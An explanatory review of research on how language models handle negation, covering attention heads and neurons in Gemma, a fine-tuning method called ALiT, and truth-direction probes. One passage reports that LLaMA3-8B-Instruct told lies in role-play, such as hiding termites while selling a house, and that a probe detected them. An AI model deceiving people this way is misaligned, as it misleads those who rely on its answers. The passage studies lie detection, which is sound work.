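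People also react differently to odd negations than to natural ones. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, recorded the brain activity of 24 students as they read true and false sentences. They measured the N400, a dip in voltage that peaks roughly 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is harder to fit into the meaning so far. In natural sentences like "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", words that made the sentence false produced a larger N400 than words that made it true, as in affirmative sentences. The readers had evidently taken "isn't" into account at once.

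In sentences like "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous", true and false words produced similar responses. Other readers had rated such sentences 4.77 out of 5 for truth but only 1.93 for naturalness. "Paris" as a reply to the question about Spain is likewise true but pointless. The objection therefore has some force, because models struggle with a kind of negation that people also find unnatural. But the readers still knew the sentences were true, so the unnaturalness slowed or changed their first reaction without preventing understanding.

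If models were correcting apparent typing errors, the form of the negation should matter a lot, since "by no means" is hard to type by accident. The form had some influence in one analysis, where Gemma 3-12B repeated its original answer for some forms and changed it for others on 150 of 400 factual questions. Separate failure rates for the four forms would show whether "by no means" prevents most of the repetition. Stating in the prompt that the negation is intentional would be an even simpler test.

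### From "not" to "Paris" in Gemma 3-12B

To find out how a successful answer arises, Yoon and colleagues studied 1,540 pairs in which Gemma 3-12B gave a suitable alternative. They divided each prompt into the negation, the words that identify the answer (such as "Spain"), the words that name its category ("the capital of") and the last position. Their main measure starts from the gap

*g* = log P(alternative) − log P(original answer),

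and records how far an intervention on the negated prompt moves this gap back towards its value on the plain prompt:

share moved back = (*g* on negated prompt − *g* after intervention) / (*g* on negated prompt − *g* on plain prompt).

Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is −6 on the plain question and +2 on the negated one. An intervention that lowers *g* on the negated question from +2 to +0.8 reverses 1.2 of the 8-point difference, or 15%.

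To trace the route through the category words described earlier, the researchers then replaced only the part of the attention output that came from one group of words. Replacing what the category words receive from "not" moved the gap back by 15.1% at most, and replacing what the last position receives from the category words moved it back by 21.9%, compared with 1.3% for the direct path. These figures come from separate interventions, so they don't prove that the same information travels the whole route. Other words in the prompt contributed as much as the category words.

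At the last position, negation changes the internal vector in much the same way for different questions. The average cosine similarity between a single question's change and the mean change was 0.853 at layer 22 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment). Subtracting the mean change from the vector at layer 25 restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Yoon and colleagues call this direction the negation signal. In their account, it triggers later parts of the model to produce an alternative, without itself specifying "Paris".

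A cosine similarity of 0.853 is high, but it leaves about 27% of a change's squared length (1 − 0.853²) outside the shared direction. That remainder could include information about what the question excludes. The figure would also be more informative with a neutral comparison, since inserting a word like "currently" in the same place might shift the vector consistently too.

Removing the signal affected some models more than others. At the layer used for the main comparison, removal raised the rate at which Gemma 3-12B gave the original answer from 4.6% to 41.8%. The rate rose from 1.1% to 11.6% for Qwen3.5-9B and barely changed for Llama 3.1-8B (19.6% to 19.7%), but that layer was a poor choice for Llama. In a later experiment on factual questions, removal at layer 14 moved Llama's gap back by 21%, while the best result for Qwen was 5%. A single strong negation signal may therefore be more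 typical of Gemma than of language models in general.

### Weaker recall, a category and a favourite

Yoon and colleagues distinguish three changes in Gemma 3-12B after the signal arrives. Some heads, including 31.13, attend less to words such as "Spain" and so retrieve less support for "Madrid". Other heads attend more to the category words, which keeps the answer a city. Some MLP neurons then increase support for particular members of the category, such as "Paris".

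To test these parts, the researchers returned them to the values they have on the plain question, or exaggerated the changes that negation had caused. They measured the results as changes in log-probability, where +1 multiplies a probability by about 2.7:

| Intervention on negated prompts | Original answer | Alternative | Gap moved back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore what head 31.13 takes from words like "Spain" | +0.13 | −0.03 | 0.8% |
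| Restore five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4% |
| Restore 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7% |
| Restore the heads and neurons | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2% |
| Double the neurons' changes | −8.26 | −1.06 | −28.2% |

Restoring random heads moved the gap by about 2%, and restoring random neurons hardly moved it, so the selected heads and neurons matter. They also carry much of the signal's effect. On factual questions, removing the signal moved the gap back by 32.3%, but by only 9.2% when the selected heads and neurons were held at their normal negated values.

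The three roles are less distinct than the summary suggests. Head 31.13 is the leading example of weaker recall, yet restoring what it takes from the answer-bearing words made the original answer only about 14% more likely. Head 25.8 is supposed to support the category, but on negated prompts it also works against the original answer. Removing its output made the original answer more than four times as likely (+1.47) and the alternative less likely (−0.49). It also supported candidates in the category slightly less with negation than without it.

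Log-probabilities can't separate suppression of "Madrid" from promotion of "Paris", because all the probabilities must add up to 1. The comparable changes in the table therefore don't establish that the neurons do both in comparable amounts. Suppose "Madrid" has a probability of 5%, "Paris" has 60% and all other words share 35%. If an intervention raises only the logit of "Madrid" until its probability is 90%, the others must shrink to 10% in total, and "Paris" drops to 6.3%. The log-probability of "Madrid" has risen by 2.9 and that of "Paris" has fallen by 2.3, although the logit of "Paris" did not change. The row for restoring the neurons shows a similar pattern, so it is compatible with almost pure suppression.

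Doubling the neurons' changes is more informative. If the neurons only pushed the original answer down, the alternative should gain some of the freed probability. Instead, the alternative's probability fell to about a third of its previous value. Yoon and colleagues report that doubling still strengthened the alternative relative to other members of its category, so some of the probability must have gone to words outside the category or to words they didn't compare. They conclude that doubling mainly suppresses. Doubled activations may lie outside the model's normal range, though. Reporting separate logits for the original answer, the alternative and a set of other cities would show the balance between suppression and promotion more directly.

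### Are the neurons specific to negation?

The top 1% of neurons account for 39.7% of the positive effect, and the top 10% for 75.5%. If the neurons' scores followed a bell curve centred on zero, those shares would be only about 7% and 44%. Changes in attention are much more spread out, with the top 1% of heads accounting for 4.1% of the total. But a few neurons might account for much of the effect of almost any change to a prompt, such as replacing "Spain" with "France", and the paper doesn't test this.

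An appendix calls the selected neurons "negation-specific", but all the interventions on them used negated questions, so their role in other text remains unknown.

The neurons also vary with the kind of relation in the question, such as capitals or occupations. When Yoon and colleagues selected the top 256 neurons separately for each relation, an average of 21.5% (about 55) were also in the overall top 256. Two random sets of that size would share fewer than one neuron, so there is a common core, but most of the neurons that matter for negating a given relation are outside it.

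The role of the common core is unclear because "suppression" can mean two things. A component may actively push the score of "Madrid" down, as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small does with words that appear in the text. Or a component that normally helps to recall "Madrid" may become less active. Restoring either kind of component to its normal value would raise the score of "Madrid". If the neurons are of the second kind, they are part of factual recall, and negation only makes them less active.

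Switching off the 256 neurons while the model answers plain questions would distinguish these possibilities. If the model could no longer name Madrid as the capital of Spain, the 256 would be recall neurons. If its plain answers stayed the same but it gave those answers more often to negated questions, the case for a dedicated mechanism would be much stronger.

### Why the original answer comes back

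Yoon and colleagues found the same changes in failures as in successes, but weaker. When Gemma 3-12B answered a factual question with an alternative, the share of head 31.13's attention on the answer-bearing words dropped from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model repeated its answer, the share dropped only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Differences in question difficulty don't fully explain this gap, because among the 150 questions with mixed results, the share was 16.2% in the forms that failed and 8.5% in those that succeeded.

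To test whether heads that lose less attention in failures help cause them, the researchers removed what five of these heads took from the answer-bearing words in 606 cases where the model had repeated the original answer. The model still repeated it in 94.9% of them. Doubling the changes in the 256 neurons lowered the rate to 58.6%, and doing both lowered it to 57.6%. Insufficient change in the neurons explains many more failures than insufficient change in these heads, but over half of the failures remained after both corrections.

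Their broader explanation is that strong support for the original answer overwhelms a weak correction. The link between confidence and repetition fits this explanation, but a direct test didn't support it. The researchers measured how much the selected attention paths supported the original answer on the plain question. If stronger retrieval caused the failures, this support should have been greater in cases that later failed. It wasn't greater in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3-12B it was slightly lower (0.047 against 0.084), a difference that could be due to chance. The support that makes a model confident may come from other parts, such as MLPs in earlier layers, but the experiments don't identify them.

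### Training a stronger correction

Since "not" usually shifts a model's preferences in the right direction, though often too little, Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B to make the same shift larger. Their method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), starts from the logits at the first position of the answer, once for the plain question and once for the negated one. It then extrapolates from the first set through the second:

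target(*β*) = plain + *β* × (negated − plain), with *β* ≥ 1.

Suppose the plain question gives "Madrid" a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6, while the negated question gives them 9 and 7 (invented figures). With *β* = 1, the target is the model's existing output for the negated question, and "Madrid" still ranks first. With *β* = 4, the target gives "Madrid" 6 and "Paris" 10. The method uses the smallest *β* at which another word leads the original answer by as much as that answer led the runner-up on the plain question. Here *β* = 4. Confident answers therefore get a stronger correction. The model learns to match the target, with a penalty for changing its answers to plain questions.

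The researchers trained on PopQA, one of the two factual collections, and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a particular alternative, unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer an alternative to the original. Diversity in the table is the share of answers that differ from the most common one in their category. All figures are percentages.

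| Method | Changed answers, PopQA | Changed answers, other five benchmarks | Right kind of answer, PopQA | Diversity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.1 | 46.9 | 99.7 | 90.9 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 85.0 | 99.9 | 86.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 | 86.5 | 100.0 | 8.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95 | 89.4 | 54.0 | 75.2 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 99.2 | 42.8 | 73.6 |

ALiT was the only method that greatly reduced repetition while keeping the answers suitable and varied. After supervised fine-tuning, the most common answer in a category made up 92% of the answers, so the model had largely learned a stock reply. ALiT barely affected accuracy on plain questions, and the average score on four tests of general ability fell from 78.0% to 77.7%.

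One result conflicts with the table. In a separate analysis, ALiT changed 67.1% of answers when the original answer wasn't the model's top choice and 40.2% when it was. The overall rate should lie between those two figures, but the rates in the table are 85.0% and 96.6%. The separate analysis may weight the questions differently or use only some of them.

The success of ALiT doesn't confirm the account of the mechanism either. The method uses only output logits, not head 31.13, the 256 neurons or the shared direction, so it would work just as well if something else caused the insufficient shift. Unlikelihood training provides more direct evidence on the dispute. After being trained only to avoid the original answer, the model gave the wrong kind of answer almost half the time. The untrained model nearly always gave the right kind when it changed its answer, so its normal response to "not"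 must do more than suppress the original answer.

### Denying a property and excluding an answer

The two accounts agree that the shift "not" causes is often too small, and that the model both lowers the denied answer and favours others. They differ on what the model builds. The representation that Zhou and colleagues describe depends on what the prompt denies, whereas the answers that Gemma 3-12B favours tend to be the same whatever the original answer was, so they don't distinguish "not Madrid" from "not Rome". Keeping the category and lowering one of its members is closer to what Zhou and colleagues define as suppression.

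Much of this difference could come from the tasks. "Not a gas" describes solids and liquids, which have their own properties and names that a model can promote. "Not Madrid" leaves every other city, and these share nothing except being cities other than Madrid. A representation of that class would be of little use, so it makes more sense to represent cities in general and rule out Madrid. The same model might therefore construct an answer to the first kind of prompt and suppress one in the second.

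The two sets of figures also aren't comparable, so neither result refutes the other. Zhou and colleagues counted readable words in base models, whether or not the final answer was right. Yoon and colleagues studied models further trained to follow instructions, looked mainly at successful answers, and measured changes in probability.

A controlled comparison would use one model and one template:

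> An animal that is not an amphibian is a

> An animal that is not a frog is a

If the task explains the conflict, the model should internally produce words for other classes of animal on the first prompt and mostly lower the score of "frog" on the second. If construction is the general rule, the second prompt should also produce a representation that changes with the excluded animal and promotes suitable alternatives.

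The two explanations of failure may also overlap. When head 31.13 in Gemma keeps attending to "Spain" and supports "Madrid", it resembles the shortcut heads of Zhou and colleagues. They treat such behaviour as a competing mechanism, while Yoon and colleagues treat it as incomplete suppression of normal recall. Both papers place it just after the layers that bring the effect of "not" to the last position. But Yoon and colleagues corrected few failures by removing the contributions of five heads, whereas disabling all late attention helped considerably in Zhou and colleagues' study. Disabling all late attention in Gemma on questions about named answers would show whether the shortcut involves many more heads or matters mainly when a prompt denies a property.

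### How people process "not"

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"* (Mayo, Schul and Burnstein, 2004) compares two models of how people process negation. In the fusion model, a reader turns "not guilty" into "innocent" and thinks about innocence. In the schema-plus-tag model, which goes back to Clark and Chase (1972), the reader thinks about guilt and attaches a mental "not" to it. Fusion resembles building a new answer. The tag model has no close counterpart in either account of language models, since it keeps the original idea active instead of suppressing it.

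In their first experiment, about 50 students read descriptions in Hebrew, such as "Tom is not a tidy person", and judged whether a second sentence fitted the description. After a negated description, they were faster to reject "Tom's clothes are folded neatly in his closet" than to accept that Tom forgets where he left his car keys, even counting only correct judgements. The word "tidy" had apparently brought tidy behaviour to mind, as the tag model predicts.

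The second experiment separated traits with a ready opposite, such as tidy and messy, from traits without one, such as romantic or creative. Mayo and colleagues concluded that this difference determines how people encode a negation. People tend to use the opposite if one is readily available, and otherwise think of the denied trait first. If language models show a comparable split, we would expect them to construct a new answer for "not a gas" and use a different process for "not Madrid", since Madrid has no opposite.

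Even with adjectives, the result need not be a full opposite. Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) found, as their title puts it, that *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*. Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024), in *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, summarise the finding by saying that people first interpret a negated adjective as if it were affirmative, then shift towards the opposite meaning without quite reaching it. Zhou and colleagues cite the study as support for construction. It does support a changed representation, but treating "not hot" as a weaker form of "hot" is quite different from replacing "not gas" with "solid".

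Yoon and colleagues draw a sharper contrast, in which people use the original answer to work out what to exclude and models merely suppress it. The human evidence is more mixed. Nieuwland and Kuperberg's results contradict the idea that people always process the affirmative meaning first, and Mayo and colleagues found that whether they do depends on the available opposites. Participants in these studies also read the denied word in a sentence, so they didn't have to recall it. For a direct comparison, psychologists could ask people what is not the capital of Spain, then measure how quickly they recognise the word "Madrid".

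## Do models represent truth separately from wording, and do their answers use it?

To judge whether "Paris is not in France" is true, a model needs both a fact about Paris and the polarity of the sentence. Four sentences show how the two interact:

| Sentence | Association | Polarity | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | +1 | −1 | −1 |
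| Paris is not in Australia | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Association is +1 if the city and the country belong together and −1 if they don't. In every row,

truth = association × polarity.

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could learn to track either association or truth, because the two always agree in those sentences. If it tracks association, it will be right about every affirmative sentence and wrong about every negated one. A probe that tracks polarity gives both negated sentences the same score, so it can't rank them.

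Researchers usually measure such a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe that reads association has an AUROC of 0 on negated sentences, so a result far below 0.5 suggests that the probe has learned something systematic other than truth.

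Text that contains associated words also tends to be more probable. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared the truth of sentences about cities with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave them. The correlation was 0.85 for affirmative sentences and −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country. A probe that only registered how probable the text was could therefore look like a truth detector on affirmative sentences.

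### A general truth direction and one that flips

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a model's internal vectors, and it did so with high accuracy. Their training statements were all affirmative. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) showed that the classifier failed on negated statements, and concluded that it had learned something that only correlated with truth in its training data.

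Marks and Tegmark suspected that "close association" was one such feature. In LLaMA-2-13B, they looked for the axis that best separated true from false sentences about cities, then did the same for the negated sentences. The two axes pointed in opposite directions in early layers, were at right angles further on, and lined up in later layers.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a formula that explains this pattern. They approximated the vector at the end of a sentence as

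vector ≈ *μ* + truth × *G* + truth × polarity × *P*,

where *μ* is the average vector for sentences of the same topic and polarity. *G* is a general truth direction, which points from false to true whether or not a sentence is negated. *P* is a polarity-sensitive truth direction, which points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. They estimated both by least squares from labelled sentences.

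The last term has a simpler meaning in the sentences about Paris. Since truth is association × polarity, truth × polarity is association × polarity², and polarity² is always 1. The formula therefore becomes

vector ≈ *μ* + truth × *G* + association × *P*,

so the polarity-sensitive truth direction is the direction of association.

Now train a probe on affirmative sentences by taking the average vector for true sentences minus the average for false ones. The result points along *G* + *P*. How it scores the four sentences, after subtracting *μ*, depends on which of the two directions is longer. The figures below are invented and assume that *G* and *P* are at right angles, with lengths of 1 or 2:

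| Sentence | Vector minus *μ* | Score if *P* is twice as long | Score if both have length 1 | Score if *G* is twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | *G* + *P* | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | −*G* − *P* | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −*G* + *P* | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | *G* − *P* | −3 | 0 | 3 |

The probe classifies affirmative sentences correctly in every case. On negated sentences, it swaps true and false if association is the stronger component, cannot tell true from false if the two components are equal, and is correct if truth is stronger. These three cases correspond to the opposed, perpendicular and aligned axes that Marks and Tegmark saw from early to late layers.

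Bürger and colleagues tested the formula mainly on the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA3-8B, using vectors from layer 12. They learned the directions from five topics and tested them on a sixth. Along *G*, true sentences separated from false ones with an AUROC close to 1, for both affirmative and negated sentences. Along *P*, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative sentences and close to 0 for negated ones. The researchers found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families.

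### The balance shifts from layer to layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed that the choice of layer 12 mattered a lot. They trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only affirmative sentences about cities. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but the probes in the middle layers generalised well.

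They also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the vectors lay along each direction. At layer 7, *P* accounted for about 38% and *G* for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, *G* accounted for more than *P*, whose share was shrinking. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions found by Bürger and colleagues reflects a transition rather than a permanent feature of how models represent truth.

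The model's early layers seem to represent whether Paris and France are associated, and its later layers mostly whether the sentence is true. The paper describes the early probes as capturing mainly the polarity of a sentence, which can't be quite right, because "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" have the same polarity. A probe that read polarity would therefore rank negated sentences at chance. An AUROC near 0 requires a signal that differs between those two sentences and has the wrong sign, as association does.

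This also affects a claim about model size. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative sentences for six topics, tested them on the negated versions, and counted an AUROC above 0.5 as a success:

| Model | Topics with successful transfer to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
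| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that a consistent truth direction emerges only in capable models, and that earlier failures were due more to the models than to the probes. But they tested each model at a single layer, the one where the difference between true and false sentences was largest relative to the variation within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong in the instruct version. Small differences between topics could therefore push the AUROC above or below 0.5.

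Poulis and colleagues also report consistently strong transfer between plain and negated sentences about cities in three other models, including Gemma-2-2b-it, which has only 2.1 billion parameters. So a model doesn't seem to need 70 billion parameters to separate truth from association in simple sentences. Larger models may still have a more consistent truth direction across topics. Marks and Tegmark found that "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences separated in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B but in a common direction in the 70B model.

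### "And" and "or" are easier tests than "not"

If a model represents truth in general, a probe trained on single statements should also work on statements joined by "and" or "or". All of Bao and colleagues' probes did so in Llama-3.1-8B, again with 0.5 as the threshold for success. The probes did better on "and" statements than on "or" statements for three topics: animal classes, element symbols, and Spanish words. Bao and colleagues suggest that the model may be worse at interpreting "or" statements.

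This success is weaker evidence that models represent truth than it appears. Bao and colleagues joined only affirmative statements, so a probe could succeed by adding up the associations in the two halves. The sum is +2 if both halves are right, 0 if one is, and −2 if neither is. A conjunction is true only at +2, and a disjunction is false only at −2. Every true conjunction therefore scores higher than every false one, and the same holds for disjunctions, so the AUROC for each set is 1 even if the model ignores "and" and "or".

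If one half of a sentence is right and the other wrong, as with "Paris is in France" and "Dortmund is in Spain", joining them with "and" makes the sentence false, while joining them with "or" makes it true. The associations between city and country add up to 0 either way. A researcher could write every sentence in both forms, mix them in one test set, and check whether the probe ranks the "or" version higher.

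Bürger and colleagues came closer to this by measuring accuracy, which requires a fixed dividing line between true and false. Their classifier, trained only on single affirmative and negated statements, classified both conjunctions and disjunctions more accurately than ordinary logistic regression did. It uses *G* and a second direction for the sentence's polarity, which lets the dividing line differ between affirmative and negated sentences.

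They also looked for a third direction. For each topic and sentence type, they separately averaged the vectors of true and false sentences, then analysed how those averages varied. Two directions captured more than 60% of the variation for affirmative and negated sentences, and adding conjunctions, disjunctions or German translations didn't reveal a significant third direction.

In a different test, Bürger and colleagues removed *G* and *P* from the training vectors. A probe trained on affirmative and negated sentences about cities then no longer worked on other topics. When they added conjunctions to its training data, it worked again on conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics. Some information about joined sentences therefore lies outside the two directions, though it added little to a probe that could use *G* and *P*.

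### A probe can be right when the model's answer is wrong

Most of these experiments feed a model a bare sentence and read the model's internal vector at the end of the sentence. The model isn't answering anything, so it could compute a truth value there and never use it. Bürger and colleagues also tested replies. They put LLaMA3-8B-Instruct in role-play scenarios, such as selling a house with hidden termites, and sorted its replies into lies and truthful answers. Their classifier, trained only on simple factual statements, distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clear truthful replies with an average accuracy of 93.8%. When the model lied, its internal vectors still tended to mark the reply as false.

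The truth direction also depends on where in the prompt it is measured. Poulis and colleagues compared the bare sentence "The city of Paris is in France." with a prompt that asked whether the sentence was correct and ended with "Answer:". For simple factual sentences, the truth directions in the two cases were almost at right angles. When the researchers kept the question but removed the answer cue, the direction was much like the one for the bare sentence. The model therefore seems to represent truth differently when it is about to answer, so its answer may not depend on a direction found at the end of a sentence.

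Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, compared probes with models' stated judgments. To get the stated judgments, they asked a multiple-choice question about whether a statement was true, with six worked examples in the prompt. They altered the statements with typos, unusual word order, translation and negation, and measured how unfamiliar each altered set was to the model.

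On simple statements in their original form, a linear probe and the stated judgment of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Both got worse as statements became less familiar, but the stated judgment fell faster, with a standardised slope of −0.64 compared with −0.43 for the probe. The slopes combine all the alterations to the statements, so they don't measure the effect of negation specifically.

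Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each altered set. In negated sentences, polarity is always −1, so truth is association with its sign reversed, and a new probe can learn that reversal from its labels. Its success therefore shows that true and false negated sentences have different vectors, but not that the model has computed which are true. The same issue affects the most detailed study of how answers use represented truth.

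### Perfect probes and poor answers in base models

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns that into an answer. Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues. Most of the study concerns whether models can tell human texts from AI texts. Post-training made models worse at this on average, but it improved their performance on negated statements.

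Laubrock took 748 pairs of true and false negated statements from Marks and Tegmark's data, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether each was true or false. The score for an answer was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", averaged over both orders of naming the options. The measure of how well these scores ranked the statements was sensitivity, written *d*′:

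*d*′ = √2 × *z*(AUROC).

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. If the scores of true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width, *d*′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. A *d*′ of 0 means the scores rank true statements above false ones no more often than chance, and a negative value means false statements tend to score higher than true ones. With 748 pairs, the highest value Laubrock's method can return is 4.54, which indicates a perfect or almost perfect ranking.

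Sensitivity (*d*′) is useful here because it is unaffected by a general preference for one answer. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, two models with open training data, output "False" for almost every negated statement. Their accuracy would be about 50% however they ranked the statements, but *d*′ shows whether their preference for "False" was weaker when a statement was true.

| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers after supervised fine-tuning | Answers, final model |
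|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | not released | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | not released | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 |

A *d*′ of 0.80 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, so OLMo 2's base model gave a true statement a higher score than a false one about 71% of the time. The figure for Apertus was only about 27%, so it usually gave the false statement the higher score. Supervised fine-tuning corrected the answers of both models. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 needed no such correction, and OLMo 3 became slightly worse. The figures for the Gemma base models are less reliable, because those models put a quarter or less of their probability on the two answer words.

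Laubrock interprets the probes' perfect accuracy as evidence that the base models had already combined the fact with the negation but did not use the result in their answers. On this interpretation, fine-tuning mainly taught the models to use it.

The probes can't establish that, because Laubrock trained and tested them only on negated statements. A probe that detected whether two terms are associated, and reversed the sign, would also score 4.54. The base models may therefore have represented that Bokaro is associated with India, and that the sentence contained "not", without combining the two.

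Another of Laubrock's results favours this simpler account. A probe trained on affirmative statements in the same base model ranked the negated ones backwards, with a *d*′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. As in the Paris example, the direction the probe learned evidently reflected association more strongly than truth. After fine-tuning, the same procedure gave +0.69 and +3.05. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how the models represented negated statements, at least at the point where they answered, and not just how they read out an existing truth value.

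Laubrock suggests that the base models' answers may have followed this association-like direction, but didn't test this statement by statement. It would explain why Apertus tended toward the wrong answers, since a model relying on association would rate "Bokaro is not in India" as more acceptable than "Bokaro is not in China". Training one probe on affirmative and negated statements together would help decide between the two accounts, because the probe couldn't then separate true from false statements by association or polarity alone.

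### Where fine-tuning makes the difference

To find which layers held the repair, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of the other, which is called model stitching. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, which both have 32 layers, the first 8 could come from the base model without damaging the fine-tuned model's answers. On a subset of 300 pairs, where the highest possible *d*′ was 4.15, these stitched models scored 3.76 for OLMo 2 and 4.15 for Apertus. When the first 16 layers came from the base model, *d*′ fell to 0.38 and −0.94. The changes responsible for the repair were therefore mostly in layers 9 to 16.

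Zhou and colleagues found that attention carries the effect of "not" to the end of the prompt at roughly the same point in Llama-3.1-8B, around layer 14. The models and tasks differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but in both results the important steps come well before the last layers.

Laubrock then located the repair within the prompt by copying internal states from the fine-tuned model into the base model. The prompt asked the question first, then gave the statement, and ended with an instruction to answer in one word and the cue "Answer:". The table shows how much of the difference in *d*′ between OLMo 2's two versions each copy transferred, on 100 pairs:

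| Layer of the copied states | Statement only | Positions after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

At layer 12, most of the repair was at the positions of the statement's words, and the base model's upper layers could use it without fine-tuning. By layer 16, it had reached the positions after the statement. From layer 20 on, the last position alone carried 89% of the repair.

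Apertus reached the same result differently. Copying the statement transferred at most 23% of the repair, while copying the positions after it transferred 46% at layer 6 and 96% at layer 10. In the two Gemma 3 models, the positions after the statement carried all or nearly all of the repair from about the middle of the network on. In earlier layers, the results varied. At layer 16 of Gemma 3 12B, a third of the way through the network, the instruction and question before the statement carried most of the repair.

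OLMo 2 provides the best evidence that fine-tuning can change the representation itself. When Laubrock put the statement before the question, copying the statement's representation at layer 12 still transferred 75% of the repair. Nothing up to that point in the text had indicated that the model would have to judge the statement, so fine-tuning must have changed how it encoded negated statements in general.

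The copied states include everything a position has gathered from earlier words, so they show where the repair is at a given layer, not where the model computed it. Both kinds of experiment also replace whole layers or whole stretches of text. Their results fit the view that negation is computed in stages, but a few heads in layers 9 to 16 could still be doing the essential step.

Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data for a possible cause of the improvement. The mixture for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false among about 939,000 conversations, and the mixture for Apertus an estimated 2,300. These requests could have taught the models to handle negation, but so could mathematics and other tasks that reward careful reading. No experiment tested whether the improvement disappears when either kind of data is removed.

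### Moving a model along the truth direction

Changing a truth value inside the model tests more directly whether its answers use that value. Marks and Tegmark first ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt with two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and on a version with Toronto in place of Chicago. They then copied states from the Toronto run into the Chicago run one at a time, a method called patching. States at the name of the city, the end of the sentence and the end of the prompt pushed the answer towards "TRUE".

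The states at the end of the sentence are of interest because they come after the city but before the answer. Marks and Tegmark supposed that these states represent whether the statement is true. In this example they could equally represent how strongly the city is associated with Canada, since the sentence is affirmative and changing the city changes both. The same experiment with "is not in Canada" would produce a different pattern if the states represented association, because the model would still have to combine that association with "not" later.

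Marks and Tegmark then intervened on truth directions themselves, and report that they could make models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The most effective directions came from the simplest method, subtracting the average vector of false statements from that of true ones. However, any direction learned from affirmative sentences mixes truth with association. If a direction represents truth alone, adding it to a model's activations should make the model more inclined to accept both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in France". Bürger and colleagues didn't intervene on *G* and *P*, and list this as future work.

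Laubrock intervened on negated statements by moving the layer-21 vector at the answer position two standard deviations along the direction that separates true from false negated statements. In the fine-tuned models, this shifted answers toward the intended answer more than the control directions did. It multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 1.4 in Apertus and 2.9 in OLMo 2 (log-odds increases of 0.36 and 1.07). In the base models, the effect was no clearer than that of the controls.

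That contrast is weaker than it appears. In the fine-tuned models, the truth direction was practically identical to the direction along which the answers varied. Pushing along it changes the model's decision, as one of the swaps by Doan and colleagues may also have done, but doesn't show that an earlier truth value produced the decision. Laubrock therefore treats the result as a consistency check. In the base models, even the direction along which the answers varied outperformed only some of the controls, so the method could easily have missed a real effect in them.

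### Could a truth direction be a by-product?

Suppose a probe trained on both kinds of sentence correctly separates all four sentences about Paris. The model must then have already combined association and polarity in some way other than adding them, which may suggest that it has a mechanism for truth. In a plain sum, "not" would shift every score by the same amount, as with "not a gas" and "not a solid", so it could never reverse their order.

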